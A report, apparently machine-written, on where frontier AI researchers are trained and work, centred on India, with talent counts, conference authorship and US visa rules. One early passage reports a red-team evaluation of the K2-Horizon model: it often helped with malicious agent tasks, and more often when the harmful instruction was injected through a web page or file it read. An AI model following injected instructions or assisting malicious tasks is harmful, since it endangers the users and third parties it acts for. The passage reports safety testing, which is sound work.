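# Where Frontier AI Talent Comes From as Development Spreads to Lower-Income Regions

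## What counts as frontier AI talent, and how it is traced

Frontier AI talent means the researchers and engineers who can design, train, evaluate or secure the most capable AI models. This small group excludes the far larger number of people who use AI models at work or adapt them for a business. Many of its members took their first degree in a country that the World Bank classes as low or middle income, such as China or India, and now work in another country. Governments pay for courses, visa schemes and computing centres in the hope of getting more of these people.

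Five links connect a country's AI education to the rules on AI safety. The first is education, in which a student takes a degree, usually at home, and learns enough mathematics and programming to enter the field. The second is migration, as some graduates leave for a doctorate or a job and some of those later return (net flow is arrivals minus departures over a stated period). The third is employment, because people learn much of the craft of training large models on the job. The fourth is computing power, which limits the size of model that anyone who stays at home can train. The fifth is influence, meaning whether these people, or the countries where they studied, change how developers test, release and control their models. Any link can fail while the others hold, so a country can train thousands of good engineers and still have no say in the rules.

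### The work behind a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the data and decisions behind their models. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from first experiment to release. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. This stage uses most of the computing, so the team could not rely on trial and error at full size. It extrapolated from small experiments to choose the mix of data and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. The skill is in knowing which small results will hold at a larger scale. A shorter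 stage followed, on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, and increased the length of text the model could handle.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. The K2 team trained five specialist versions this way, for search, tool use and other domains, and merged them into one. Every stage depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads the work over many chips. Developers evaluate the model throughout, partly to check whether a new stage has damaged existing abilities.

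Safety work needs its own engineering. The K2 team built sealed test environments and gave the largest model 254 malicious tasks to carry out as an agent. The model gave no usable help in 58.3% of them. That rate fell to 37.5% when the harmful instruction was in a web page or file that the model had to read. The team advises against letting any of its models act unattended with broad authority. The team did not test for help with chemical or biological weapons.

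Lists of contributors give some idea of how teams divide the work. *K2-Horizon* lists 30 core contributors for post-training data and 13 for pre-training methods and infrastructure, with no separate heading for safety. In *A.X K2 Technical Report*, Baek, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 43 people behind a model supported by the South Korean government, including 20 who worked on data, 18 on the model and two on computing infrastructure. Two teams are too few to generalise from, and suppliers may do some of the infrastructure work. Still, even a team that builds large models may have only a few people who have kept a large training run going.

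K2-Horizon is also not full scale. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which puts the first two training stages of its largest model at about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about ten models would pass 10²⁶ operations by 2026, which is about forty times as many. An engineer from the Abu Dhabi team has done every kind of work that a frontier model needs, but on a smaller scale.

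Money explains most of the scarcity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026). In 2025 it spent more than ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so their staff learn from failures that outsiders never see. Some of that knowledge leaks when researchers talk or change employers, though Epoch AI doubts that leaks can make up for a tenfold gap in computing. Chips are less concentrated than these sums suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But few employers devote enough computing to a single model.

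Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, estimated that around ten thousand researchers and engineers are in the top layer, the people with this experience. He was a panellist at an event that the Atlantic Council describes in *How India's AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint for aspiring AI powers* (2026). His estimate has no published method, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

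### Three tiers of AI worker

Most published figures cover a much larger population than frontier AI talent. *Technical Tiers* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2025), a study for interface, a European think tank, sorts that population into three classes by how closely each person works with deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI models.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Example job | Typical training |
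|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI-literate staff | Digital marketing specialist | Non-technical degree, online course or bootcamp |
| 1 | Software and data professionals | Data analyst | Degree in computer science, statistics or information systems |
| 2 | AI researchers and engineers | Machine learning engineer | Master's or doctorate in machine learning, or a computing degree with that specialism |

People who have taken an online course or bootcamp but hold no technical degree fall in tier 0. This matters because governments often announce training totals. Dubai's One Million Prompters programme, for instance, aims to teach AI fundamentals to a million people between 2024 and 2027. If those million were added to Rasser's ten thousand, 99% of the total would be people whose course did not involve training a model. Their certificates may be worth having, but they show that someone can use a tool,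 while a record of training large models shows that someone has chosen the settings for an expensive run and dealt with what went wrong. A country that counts the two groups together will overestimate its frontier AI workforce.

Tier 2 includes more than frontier talent. It covers both an engineer who trains a small vision model to spot faulty parts in a factory and the person who leads pre-training at OpenAI. A tier 2 count is therefore an upper bound on the number of people with frontier experience, and is probably well above the actual number.

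Estimates of the American AI workforce depend heavily on the definition used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs and from workers whose tasks AI may change. Counts by occupation include whole professions, and counts by skill can include any vacancy that mentions a single AI skill. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) applied CSET's narrower definition and estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. CSET's older, occupation-based definition gives nearly 28 million. Job titles are also a poor guide, since 94% of vacancies for machine learning engineers involved building AI but only 52% of those for data scientists did. The 519,000 estimate assumes that each occupation's share of AI vacancies matches its share of AI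 employees, which nobody has tested directly for AI jobs.

### How researchers trace origin

Data on AI workers seldom include nationality, so researchers treat the country of a person's first university degree as their country of origin. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) supports this choice with OECD figures showing that only about 8% of bachelor's students in the organisation's mostly rich member countries come from abroad. The share is 18% in the United Kingdom and as high as 28% in Australia and New Zealand, so some people counted as British or Australian grew up elsewhere. In India it is below 0.5%, so someone with an Indian first degree is almost certainly Indian.

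However, an Indian who takes a bachelor's degree in London or California counts as British or American, and the low number of foreigners on Indian campuses does not show how many Indians make that choice. The method therefore tends to undercount talent from India, probably most among families who can pay for a foreign education. It also does not show where a person learned to train large models, which may have been in a doctoral programme or a job ten years later.

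Interface finds the degrees in professional profiles that people post online, as collected by the data company Revelio Labs. It identified about 1.6 million AI workers from 616 million profiles. People without a profile are missing, and coverage of China is thin, so a Chinese researcher who leaves California for Beijing may drop out of the data instead of being recorded as moving home.

A language model assigns each profile to a tier, which adds another source of error. It agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 71% and 87%. Interface argues that the mistakes cancel out in national totals, which is true if they are random. They will not cancel out if workers in one country describe ordinary software jobs in more fashionable terms than workers in another, and 100 test profiles are too few to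 show whether this happens.

Conference papers are a stricter filter than profiles, which don't guarantee that someone has done original research. A researcher takes the papers accepted by a leading AI conference, lists their authors, and looks up where each one studied and now works. This method misses engineers who never publish, including many who run training infrastructure, and anyone whose employer keeps results secret.

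Counts from a single conference can also change for reasons unrelated to migration. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of researchers in language AI, compares where the same people published in 2015–20 and in 2021–26. Researchers at every career stage shifted from specialist conferences towards general machine-learning ones, and the most-cited shifted least. A sample drawn only from the specialist conferences would therefore have changed even if nobody had moved to another country.

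Publication databases can miss scientists who return home after training abroad. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) links American doctoral records to later papers and treats a scientist as having possibly emigrated in any year when papers with a foreign address outnumber those with an American one. The work showed that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, leans towards Western institutions and fails to label many foreign ones, so a study that relied on those labels would miss some of these returns. Official statistics are little help as a check because they hold little detail on where elite graduates go, as Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026) point out in *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*. The safest findings are those that both profiles and papers support.

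### Hubs and lower-income regions

An established hub is a place where AI employers, researchers and capital are already concentrated, such as San Francisco, London or Beijing. Bengaluru, in India, is an established hub for engineering. Interface counts more than 880 global capability centres there, which are offices where multinationals employ their own engineering or business staff at lower cost. The city's startups have raised 46% of India's venture funding since 2016.

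Lower-income regions are the countries that the World Bank classes as low or middle income, together with the poorer states within them. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current upper limits, in gross national income per person, as $1,175 a year for low income, $4,635 for lower-middle and $14,375 for upper-middle. India, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, while Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa are upper-middle, according to *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the list from ACPE, an American accreditation body. Viet Nam and the Philippines moved up to the upper-middle band in July, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Chile and Uruguay are high-income, so not all of Latin America is lower-income.

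China is an upper-middle-income country, but it has some of the strongest AI developers in the world. So we can learn very little about India, and less about Nigeria, from any total for lower-income countries that includes China.

India's national average hides just as much variation between states. The Reserve Bank of India's *Per Capita Net State Domestic Product* puts income per person in 2024–25 at ₹387,623 in Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad, ₹380,906 in Karnataka, ₹108,572 in Uttar Pradesh and ₹69,321 in Bihar, less than a fifth of Telangana's figure. At roughly 85 rupees to the dollar, Telangana would be near the top of the World Bank's lower-middle-income band and Bihar well inside the low-income one, although state product and national income differ slightly as measures. A new AI campus in Hyderabad therefore doesn't show that training has reached India's poorer states.

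### What it means to shape a safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or voluntary, about how developers test, release and control AI models. The European Union's AI Act contains binding norms. A laboratory's practice of attacking its own model before release can become a voluntary norm once laboratories expect it of each other.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that a few companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu, set standards in practice, and that EU rules spread abroad because other countries copy or conform to them. By the "Global Majority" they mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic and racial marginalisation. They trace these countries' weak voice in AI governance to gaps in education, talent and computing. These problems do occur together,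 but closing the gaps would not necessarily strengthen these countries' voice, because a country can gain engineers while decisions about AI are still made elsewhere.

A group has shaped a norm when its own proposal can be traced into a rule, standard, test or laboratory practice. A headcount, a seat at a summit or a signature on someone else's text is not enough evidence. The African Union made a proposal of its own in its July 2024 AI strategy, which lists risks to African values and to the environment among its main categories. That proposal would meet the test once a regulator, standards body or developer adopted those categories, with a record of where they came from. The K2 team already reports how its model handles questions specific to the United Arab Emirates. This laboratory practice has a clear local origin, but it comes from a rich country and is so far limited to one laboratory.

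The words "of its own" matter most for emigrants. If an engineer from Chennai designs a test at a laboratory in San Francisco, the engineer has shaped a norm but India has not, unless the idea came from an Indian institution or answered a need that Indians had put forward. The criterion is also strict enough to miss some real influence, because an engineer who talks colleagues out of a risky release leaves no document. The lack of a trace is therefore weaker evidence against influence than a trace is for it.

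## Where AI researchers are trained and where they work

India ranks lower as the definition of AI talent gets stricter. It has the second-largest AI workforce outside China if the count includes anyone who works with AI software, but fewer leading researchers than Australia if the count includes only first authors of papers at a single conference.

### The AI workforce

The broadest count comes from Interface, which analysed 1.6 million online profiles from September 2025. The profiles cover 84 countries, not including China, each with at least 1,000 AI workers in the data. India accounts for more than 16% of the total, narrowly behind the United States. India has the most people in tier 0 (AI-literate staff) and tier 1 (software and data professionals), while the United States leads in tier 2 (AI researchers and engineers) by a shrinking margin.

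Bengaluru has more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as any American city, and also ranks first relative to population. Its total is hard to reconcile with India's 16 per cent share of the 1.6 million, which is about 256,000 people, because that would leave only about 50,000 for Hyderabad, Delhi, Pune and the rest of the country. The two figures may weight the profiles differently, so Bengaluru's rank is safer to use than its total.

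The tier figures are also uncertain because the language model that sorted the profiles got only 80 of 100 test cases right. Even random errors can inflate a small tier, because more people are wrongly moved into it from a larger tier than out of it. Germany, for example, has about 100,000 workers in tiers 0 and 1 and 17,000 in tier 2. If the model wrongly placed one in ten of the larger group in tier 2, those mistakes would account for 10,000 of the 17,000. The same error rate in the other direction would remove fewer than 2,000. India has the most workers in tiers 0 and 1, so such errors would add more people to its tier 2 count than to any other country's, which could explain some of its apparent gain on the United States.

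Interface also traces where AI workers took their first degrees. The share with an Indian degree rose in every destination shown here:

| Place of work | Indian-trained share, April 2024 | Indian-trained share, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.6% | 19.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.2% | 33.4% |
| Ireland | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| European Union | 7.7% | 8.3% |

The Indian share can rise because Indian graduates arrive or because other people leave. In the United States, the Chinese-trained share fell from 10.6% to 7.7% over the same period. The percentages also combine all three tiers, so they show that Indian graduates are a large part of the AI workforce abroad but not how many of them do research.

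A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) predicts that Indian IT firms and multinationals will retrain the existing IT workforce for AI without much prompting. It argues that this won't be enough, and that India also needs to attract and keep top-tier researchers.

### Authors and inventors

The data company Zeki uses a narrower count, identifying individuals from research papers, data repositories and new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Zeki's 2025 totals as 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Interface's figure for Bengaluru is about four times Zeki's figure for all of India, which suggests that many AI workers have no public research or model to their name.

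India's 50,460 authors and inventors are a small number for a population of roughly 1.46 billion, about 3.5 per 100,000 people. The United States has 64.8 per 100,000 and Germany 58.1, while Switzerland leads with 110.5. Brazil has only 11,100 authors and inventors, but its rate of about 5.2 per 100,000 is higher than India's.

The density of AI authors and inventors in a population is a better guide to access than to research strength, because a laboratory needs a certain number of specialists whatever the size of the country's population. If present ratios hold, a young Indian's chance of becoming an AI author or inventor in India is about one-nineteenth of a young American's chance in the United States.

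PhD holders make up 18.5% of authors and inventors in India and 42.0% in the United States. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about 9,300 people with doctorates in India and 92,600 in the United States. The United States therefore has about four times as many authors and inventors as India, but ten times as many with doctorates. Germany has slightly fewer authors and inventors than India, but about 12,500 of them have doctorates. A bachelor's is the highest degree for a third of the group in India and an eighth in the United States.

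A PhD is the usual way to get several years of supervised practice at choosing a research problem and designing experiments, though frontier work does not require one and many good engineers have none. India's low share of PhDs suggests that its authors and inventors lean towards engineering and applied work.

Stanford HAI uses the term "top" talent broadly, applying it to everyone in this dataset. The 21 countries listed have about 523,000 such people, some fifty times Martijn Rasser's estimate of ten thousand people with frontier experience worldwide. India and Brazil are the only lower-income countries on the list. The dataset covers no African country, so it can't show whether AI research is growing in Nigeria or Kenya.

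Zeki's data also leaves out China. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to Digital Science data reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Digital Science's American total is about a sixteenth of Zeki's, so its figure for China isn't comparable with Zeki's figure for India. If Zeki's data included China, India would almost certainly drop from second place to third.

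### Papers and citations

According to Stanford HAI, India produced 7.55% of the world's AI publications in computer science in 2024, slightly more than the United States (7.29%) but less than China (17.76%). Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83%, and Latin America and the Caribbean 1.21%.

These shares are rough because they cover only English-language work, and 39% of the papers had no identifiable country in OpenAlex, the database used for the count. If those papers are excluded, India's share is about 12%. The true figure depends on where the unlabelled papers came from, and OpenAlex's labels are weakest outside the West.

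India publishes about as many AI papers as the United States, but far fewer of the most cited ones. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author at an American institution, 41 had one in China and only 4 had one in India. Stanford HAI gives a country full credit for a paper if any author works there, so researchers in India may not have led all four. India's count is also small enough to change a good deal from year to year, and the ranking will shift as citations accumulate. But the gap with the United States is more than elevenfold, too wide for these caveats to explain.

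Citations measure quality only indirectly. A paper from Stanford or Google attracts readers because of where it comes from, and researchers cite people they know. These biases probably make Indian work look weaker than it is, but they could hardly account for an elevenfold difference.

### Authors at the most selective conference

Most claims about India's "top" researchers go back to one source, MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It tracked people whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, the largest of the leading AI conferences. It called them roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepts about a fifth of submissions, but the people who submit are already a select group.

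MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) studied authors from the 2019 conference. It sampled 675 of them at random, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. American institutions employed nearly 60% of these researchers, and Chinese institutions employed 10.6%. More than half worked outside the country where they earned their first degree, and over half of those expatriates came from China or India.

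The finding that Indians remember covers only the top 0.5% of AI researchers. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported that 12% of this group held an Indian first degree. Only the United States had a larger share. Almost none of these Indian-educated researchers worked in India. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, repeated the figure as 12% of the world's "top AI researchers" without mentioning that it covered only the top 0.5%.

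The conference received papers from 15,920 researchers. If the top 0.5% means 0.5% of them, the elite group had about 80 members, of whom about ten were educated in India. That is enough people to show that the most successful Indian researchers of 2019 tended to work abroad, but too few to estimate India's share precisely, because two or three more Indian authors would have changed it noticeably.

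MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with authors from the 2022 conference. It found that a fifth of the Indian-educated researchers in its broader top 20% now worked in India, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019. The 2023 report also widened the elite group from 0.5% to 2%. The one-fifth finding covers a different group from the ten or so people behind the 2020 headline, so it doesn't show that India had started to keep its most elite researchers.

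#### A third version of unknown origin

In June 2026, a "Version 3.0" of the tracker, titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, began circulating from a site called MacroPolo Archive. No author is listed, and the site's owner is not identified. *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, the site's home page, describes the site as an "independent research platform" that began as a research initiative and continues to publish. The real MacroPolo had already closed. In January 2026, the same web address still carried a farewell notice in which the team promised that no new work would appear there.

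The figures are also inconsistent. The share of top researchers educated in China is 38% on the tracker page and 47% on the home page. The method supposedly identified every author on about 9,000 papers at three conferences, but it found only 4,622 people, or about one for every two papers, even though AI papers usually have several authors. The tracker page also reports that 16% of Chinese-educated researchers worked in China in 2019, but MacroPolo's own figure for that year was 34%.

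The figures in version 3.0 are not usable because the people behind it are unknown, there is no sign that MacroPolo's team took part, and the figures contradict the work it is presented as updating.

#### The 2025 conference

In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, kept MacroPolo's method but used AI tools to enlarge the sample to more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of those sampled, 57% had taken a first degree in China and 13% in the United States. 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, which had employed the larger share in 2022.

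India's share of the authors fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. No Indian institution appeared in the ranking of leading institutions in either year, while two universities in Singapore reached the top twenty.

A country's share of researchers can shrink while their number grows. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, a country could lose half its share and still have more authors than before. India may well have gained researchers, but much more slowly than China.

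India's decline of two percentage points is also close to the limit of what these methods can detect. The Economist separately analyzed the 2025 conference and found that 51% of authors had started out in China, 凤凰网 reports. That is six points below Carnegie's figure, a larger gap than India's whole decline. Carnegie's comparison over time is stronger than a comparison between the two teams because it kept the same definitions, but the 2022 sample was much smaller and the 2025 one relied on new tools.

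The Economist also counted papers by the country where the first author worked. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, reproduces the top ten. China had 2,152 papers and the United States 1,810. South Korea was third with 244 and Britain fourth with 230. Australia was tenth with 86. India was not on the list, so it had at most 86, or about 1.5% of the papers.

In the United States, researchers who publish at the leading AI conference also tend to come from different countries than AI engineers and software staff. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample of conference authors, 27% of those working in the United States had earned their first degree in China and 11% in India. In Interface's 2025 data on the American AI workforce, Indian graduates outnumber Chinese ones by about five to two. Time cannot explain the reversal, because Carnegie found that the Chinese share of conference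 authors in the United States had grown since 2022.

### How 50,460 and 200 can both be right

The investor Rajan Anandan has said that India has about 200 top AI researchers. Zeki's count is 250 times as large. Comparing India with the United States on increasingly strict measures shows how both figures could be reasonable.

| Measure | United States | India | US figure divided by India's | Source |
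|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.29% | 7.55% | 1.0 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | 50,460 | 4.4 | Stanford HAI |
| Those with a PhD | about 92,600 | about 9,300 | 9.9 | Calculated from Stanford HAI |
| Papers in the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 4 | 11.5 | Stanford HAI |
| First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 1,810 | at most 86 | at least 21 | MUFG |

Anandan's number is close to an estimate based on the last row. If India does about as well at NeurIPS's two main rivals, ICML and ICLR, the three conferences together would have at most about 260 first authors from India in a year, with some people counted more than once. Two hundred is a sensible estimate of how many researchers in India lead papers at this level, but it would be too low for everyone who contributes to them, since each paper has four or five authors on average.

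In 2018 the Canadian company Element AI searched LinkedIn for AI researchers with doctorates and found 386 in India out of about 22,000 worldwide, FactorDaily reported. It found only 413 in China, which shows that the method missed many researchers in countries where LinkedIn was less used. So the rise from 386 to Zeki's count of about 9,300 reflects wider definitions and better data as well as real growth.

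The number of people in India who could help build a frontier model is probably above 200 and must be a small fraction of 50,460. The lower figure leaves out engineers who never publish, such as many in the Indian offices of multinationals. The higher figure includes anyone with a qualifying paper, dataset or model, and it is five times Rasser's estimate for the entire world. No existing count can narrow that range much.

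Politicians and journalists can choose among measures of AI talent, and the broadest ones are the most flattering. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* reported in 2026 that India has more workers who list AI skills on their profiles than any other country. This is a fair measure of interest in AI, but a person can list the skill after a weekend course.

### Where the leading laboratories' staff studied

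There is no reliable count of the staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals who took a first degree in India or another lower-income country. Their share of all staff at these companies would be the most useful figure for this subject.

Two published rankings of universities do not separate first degrees from later ones. Sánchez Baquedano (2025), in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities*, reports that the ten universities that supply the most OpenAI staff are all American, using data from the company Harmonic. Briefly's *New ranking* describes a chart from another data company, workforce.ai, in which Stanford is well ahead of Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. An engineer who studied at an Indian Institute of Technology and then took a master's at Stanford may appear in these rankings only as a Stanford graduate. A top-ten list can also miss a country whose graduates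 come from many institutions. Twenty Indian colleges could together supply more staff than Berkeley without any of them making the list.

There is slightly better evidence for China. According to an article on 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the people credited with work on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The same article cites a leaked list according to which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The two figures are not comparable, because the first counts any degree from a Chinese university and the second covers the origins of a small group that Meta had recruited at great expense. Neither includes a number for India.

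The Indian-trained share of the wider American AI workforce, 19%, is a poor substitute for the share at frontier laboratories. The wider workforce includes data analysts and marketing staff, whom the laboratories employ in different proportions from the rest of the economy. MacroPolo's sample, in which the share is 11%, is closer to the right population, but it dates from 2019, before the laboratories' great expansion, and includes graduate students. Repeating The Economist's exercise would give a much better answer. A researcher would take the names credited on recent models, look up each person's first degree and report how many could not be traced. This would still miss staff whom the laboratories do not credit, and it would work only for companies that publish names.

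## Who leaves, who returns, and what visa rules change

The usual route from an Indian first degree to an American AI laboratory has four steps: a student visa, a temporary permit to work after graduation, an H-1B visa for skilled workers, and a green card for permanent residence. Since 2025 the Trump administration has changed or tried to change the rules for three of these steps. A court has blocked the best-known change, a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. More Indian technology workers are returning home than two years ago, but slightly more still leave for the United States than return from it. Very few in either group are likely to be frontier researchers.

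### From student visa to green card

Until this year, foreign students could stay in the United States for as long as their course lasted. In July 2026 the administration finalised a rule that limits the stay to four years, according to ABC News' *Trump administration caps how long international students can stay in the US* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Trump Administration Ends 'Duration Of Status' Rule For Foreign Students* reports that students who need longer must apply to USCIS, the federal immigration agency, for an extension and pass biometric checks and background screening.

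A two-year master's degree fits within the limit, but a doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, so the rule most affects the students most likely to become researchers. If USCIS approves extensions routinely, the main burden will be paperwork. If its decisions are slow or hard to predict, some applicants will choose to study in Toronto or Zurich from the start.

US arrival records show that the number of Indians entering on student visas had already fallen in August 2025, the busiest month for new students, by more than 40% from a year earlier. The State Department had paused new student visa interviews for several weeks that summer, so some of these students may only have been delayed. Any effect on frontier AI will take years to appear, since a master's student who stayed away in 2025 would have entered the job market in 2027, and a doctoral student in about 2031.

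After graduation, a scheme called Optional Practical Training lets foreign students work for one year, or three if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In those three years, a graduate can get a first job in the field and try several times for an H-1B visa. The difficulty at this step comes mostly from employers. Deccan Herald's *The long way home* (2026) reports that they favour candidates who already have the right to work, and that layoffs have left fewer openings for everyone else.

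An H-1B visa lasts three years and is normally renewable once. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year, 20,000 of them for people with American advanced degrees. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap. Employers register their candidates and USCIS selects among them. Registrations for the 2027 financial year fell by 38%, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to Das, in *More Indian techies returning from US due to bleak job mkt*, a June 2026 article in Business Standard. There were about two and a half registrations for each visa, down from four a year earlier. The government now gives preference to candidates with higher salaries and advanced degrees, so a well-paid machine learning researcher whose employer applies has a better chance than before, while a junior engineer at an outsourcing firm has a worse one.

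Compared with other nationalities, Indians fare worst at the green card stage. US law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and limits each country to roughly 7% of the total. India has the same limit as Iceland, although Indians receive most H-1B visas. Many Indians wait well over a decade. They can keep renewing the H-1B during the wait, but only while an employer sponsors them. Someone who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor.

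This step is getting harder too. Das reports that the administration now expects most applicants to apply from outside the United States instead of changing status while living there. It has also proposed a $4,000 surcharge on H-1B extensions and renewals, according to Tabla, a Singapore newspaper for the Indian community. Indians would pay it more often than others because they wait longer.

IBM has ended visa and green-card support for most of its consulting roles and told affected staff to move abroad or leave the company by 31 December, according to Free Press Journal's *IBM Staff Moving From US To India Could See Nearly 80% Pay Cut* (2026). Its overseas consulting vacancies include 1,125 in India. Consulting is very different work from frontier research, but the case shows that a company can send people home without any change in the law.

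### The $100,000 fee

President Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee on 19 September 2025, and it applied to petitions filed from 21 September. One worker told Tabla that employers were unsure at first whether it covered renewals and transfers. A month later, USCIS published guidance that limited the fee mainly to workers outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. The fee would not normally apply to a graduate of an American university who moved from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving the country.

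The fee therefore left the main route into American laboratories open, but it made an engineer in Bengaluru $100,000 more expensive to hire than an equally good graduate already in California.

Federal courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. One court upheld it, but on 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 Democratic state attorneys general who had sued, holding that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised (Casey 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas*). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The government's appeal continues (Whiting 2026, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy as Appeal Continues*).

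On 18 September 2026 the administration issued a second proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026), which extends the original fee to September 2027. The extension had no immediate effect because the court order covers the same policy, according to a September 2026 update to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025). The administration also introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

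The other approach could matter more because it would reach the graduates whom the first fee mostly spared. In August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a new charge of $103,265 on every petition under the annual cap, including those for people with American advanced degrees. DHS presents the charge as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system, which gives it a different legal basis from the fee that Judge Sorokin struck down. Opponents are likely to argue, though, that no visa costs the government close to that much to process.

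A frontier laboratory could easily pay either fee. Over a three-year visa, $103,265 comes to about $34,000 a year, which is modest compared with a senior researcher's pay and trivial compared with the billions a leading laboratory spends on computing each quarter. Laboratories can also sponsor established researchers for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap.

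The proposed fee would be much harder to bear for startups and for any employer considering a junior engineer with no record yet. It would probably do most to change who works on frontier AI through its effect on these hires. A company that stops hiring junior Indian engineers in 2027 will have fewer experienced Indian staff in 2032, even if it keeps every senior researcher it wants.

### What the net-flow figures measure

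A Stanford HAI series built from Zeki's data on authors and inventors is the closest thing to a count of AI researchers crossing borders. It reports net flow as a number of people, using a 12-month rolling average. Net flow into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India's figure for 2025 was −16.9, the largest net outflow among the 21 countries tracked. Some press reports mistakenly printed India's figure as a percentage, which would mean the country had lost a sixth of its AI researchers in a year.

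The chart's figures appear to be monthly averages, though they aren't labeled as such. All 21 values for 2025 are whole numbers of twelfths, as averages of twelve monthly headcounts would be. India's is 203 divided by 12, and the American one is 312 divided by 12. If so, India lost 203 more people than it gained over the year, or about 0.4% of its 50,460 authors and inventors. The United States had a net gain of 312, compared with about 3,900 in the peak year.

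The 21 figures also nearly cancel out, leaving a combined gain of four people. This suggests that the series mostly records moves between these countries, so it may miss a researcher who goes from Bengaluru to Beijing or from Nairobi to London. India accounts for about 40% of the net losses.

India's outflow used to be far larger. Its chart's vertical scale runs down to −350, while −40 to 40 was enough for every other country except the United States. At the peak, India was probably losing around 300 people a month, or more than 3,000 a year. A description of the chart on Stanford HAI's website confirms that India's "sharply negative flow rebounds near the end".

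Part of that rebound may come from delays in the data. Someone who moved in mid-2025 may still appear at their old address in Zeki's data until their next paper comes out. This would pull the latest figures towards zero for both India and the United States. If later editions revise the 2025 figures away from zero, the recent change was smaller than it now looks.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If both percentages come from the net-flow series, US net flow (arrivals minus departures) was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. The fall from the 2022 peak is 92%, so the choice of 2017 does not exaggerate the decline. The wording is more of a problem, because net flow also falls when more people leave, so arrivals could have dropped by much less than 89%.

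#### Broader measures

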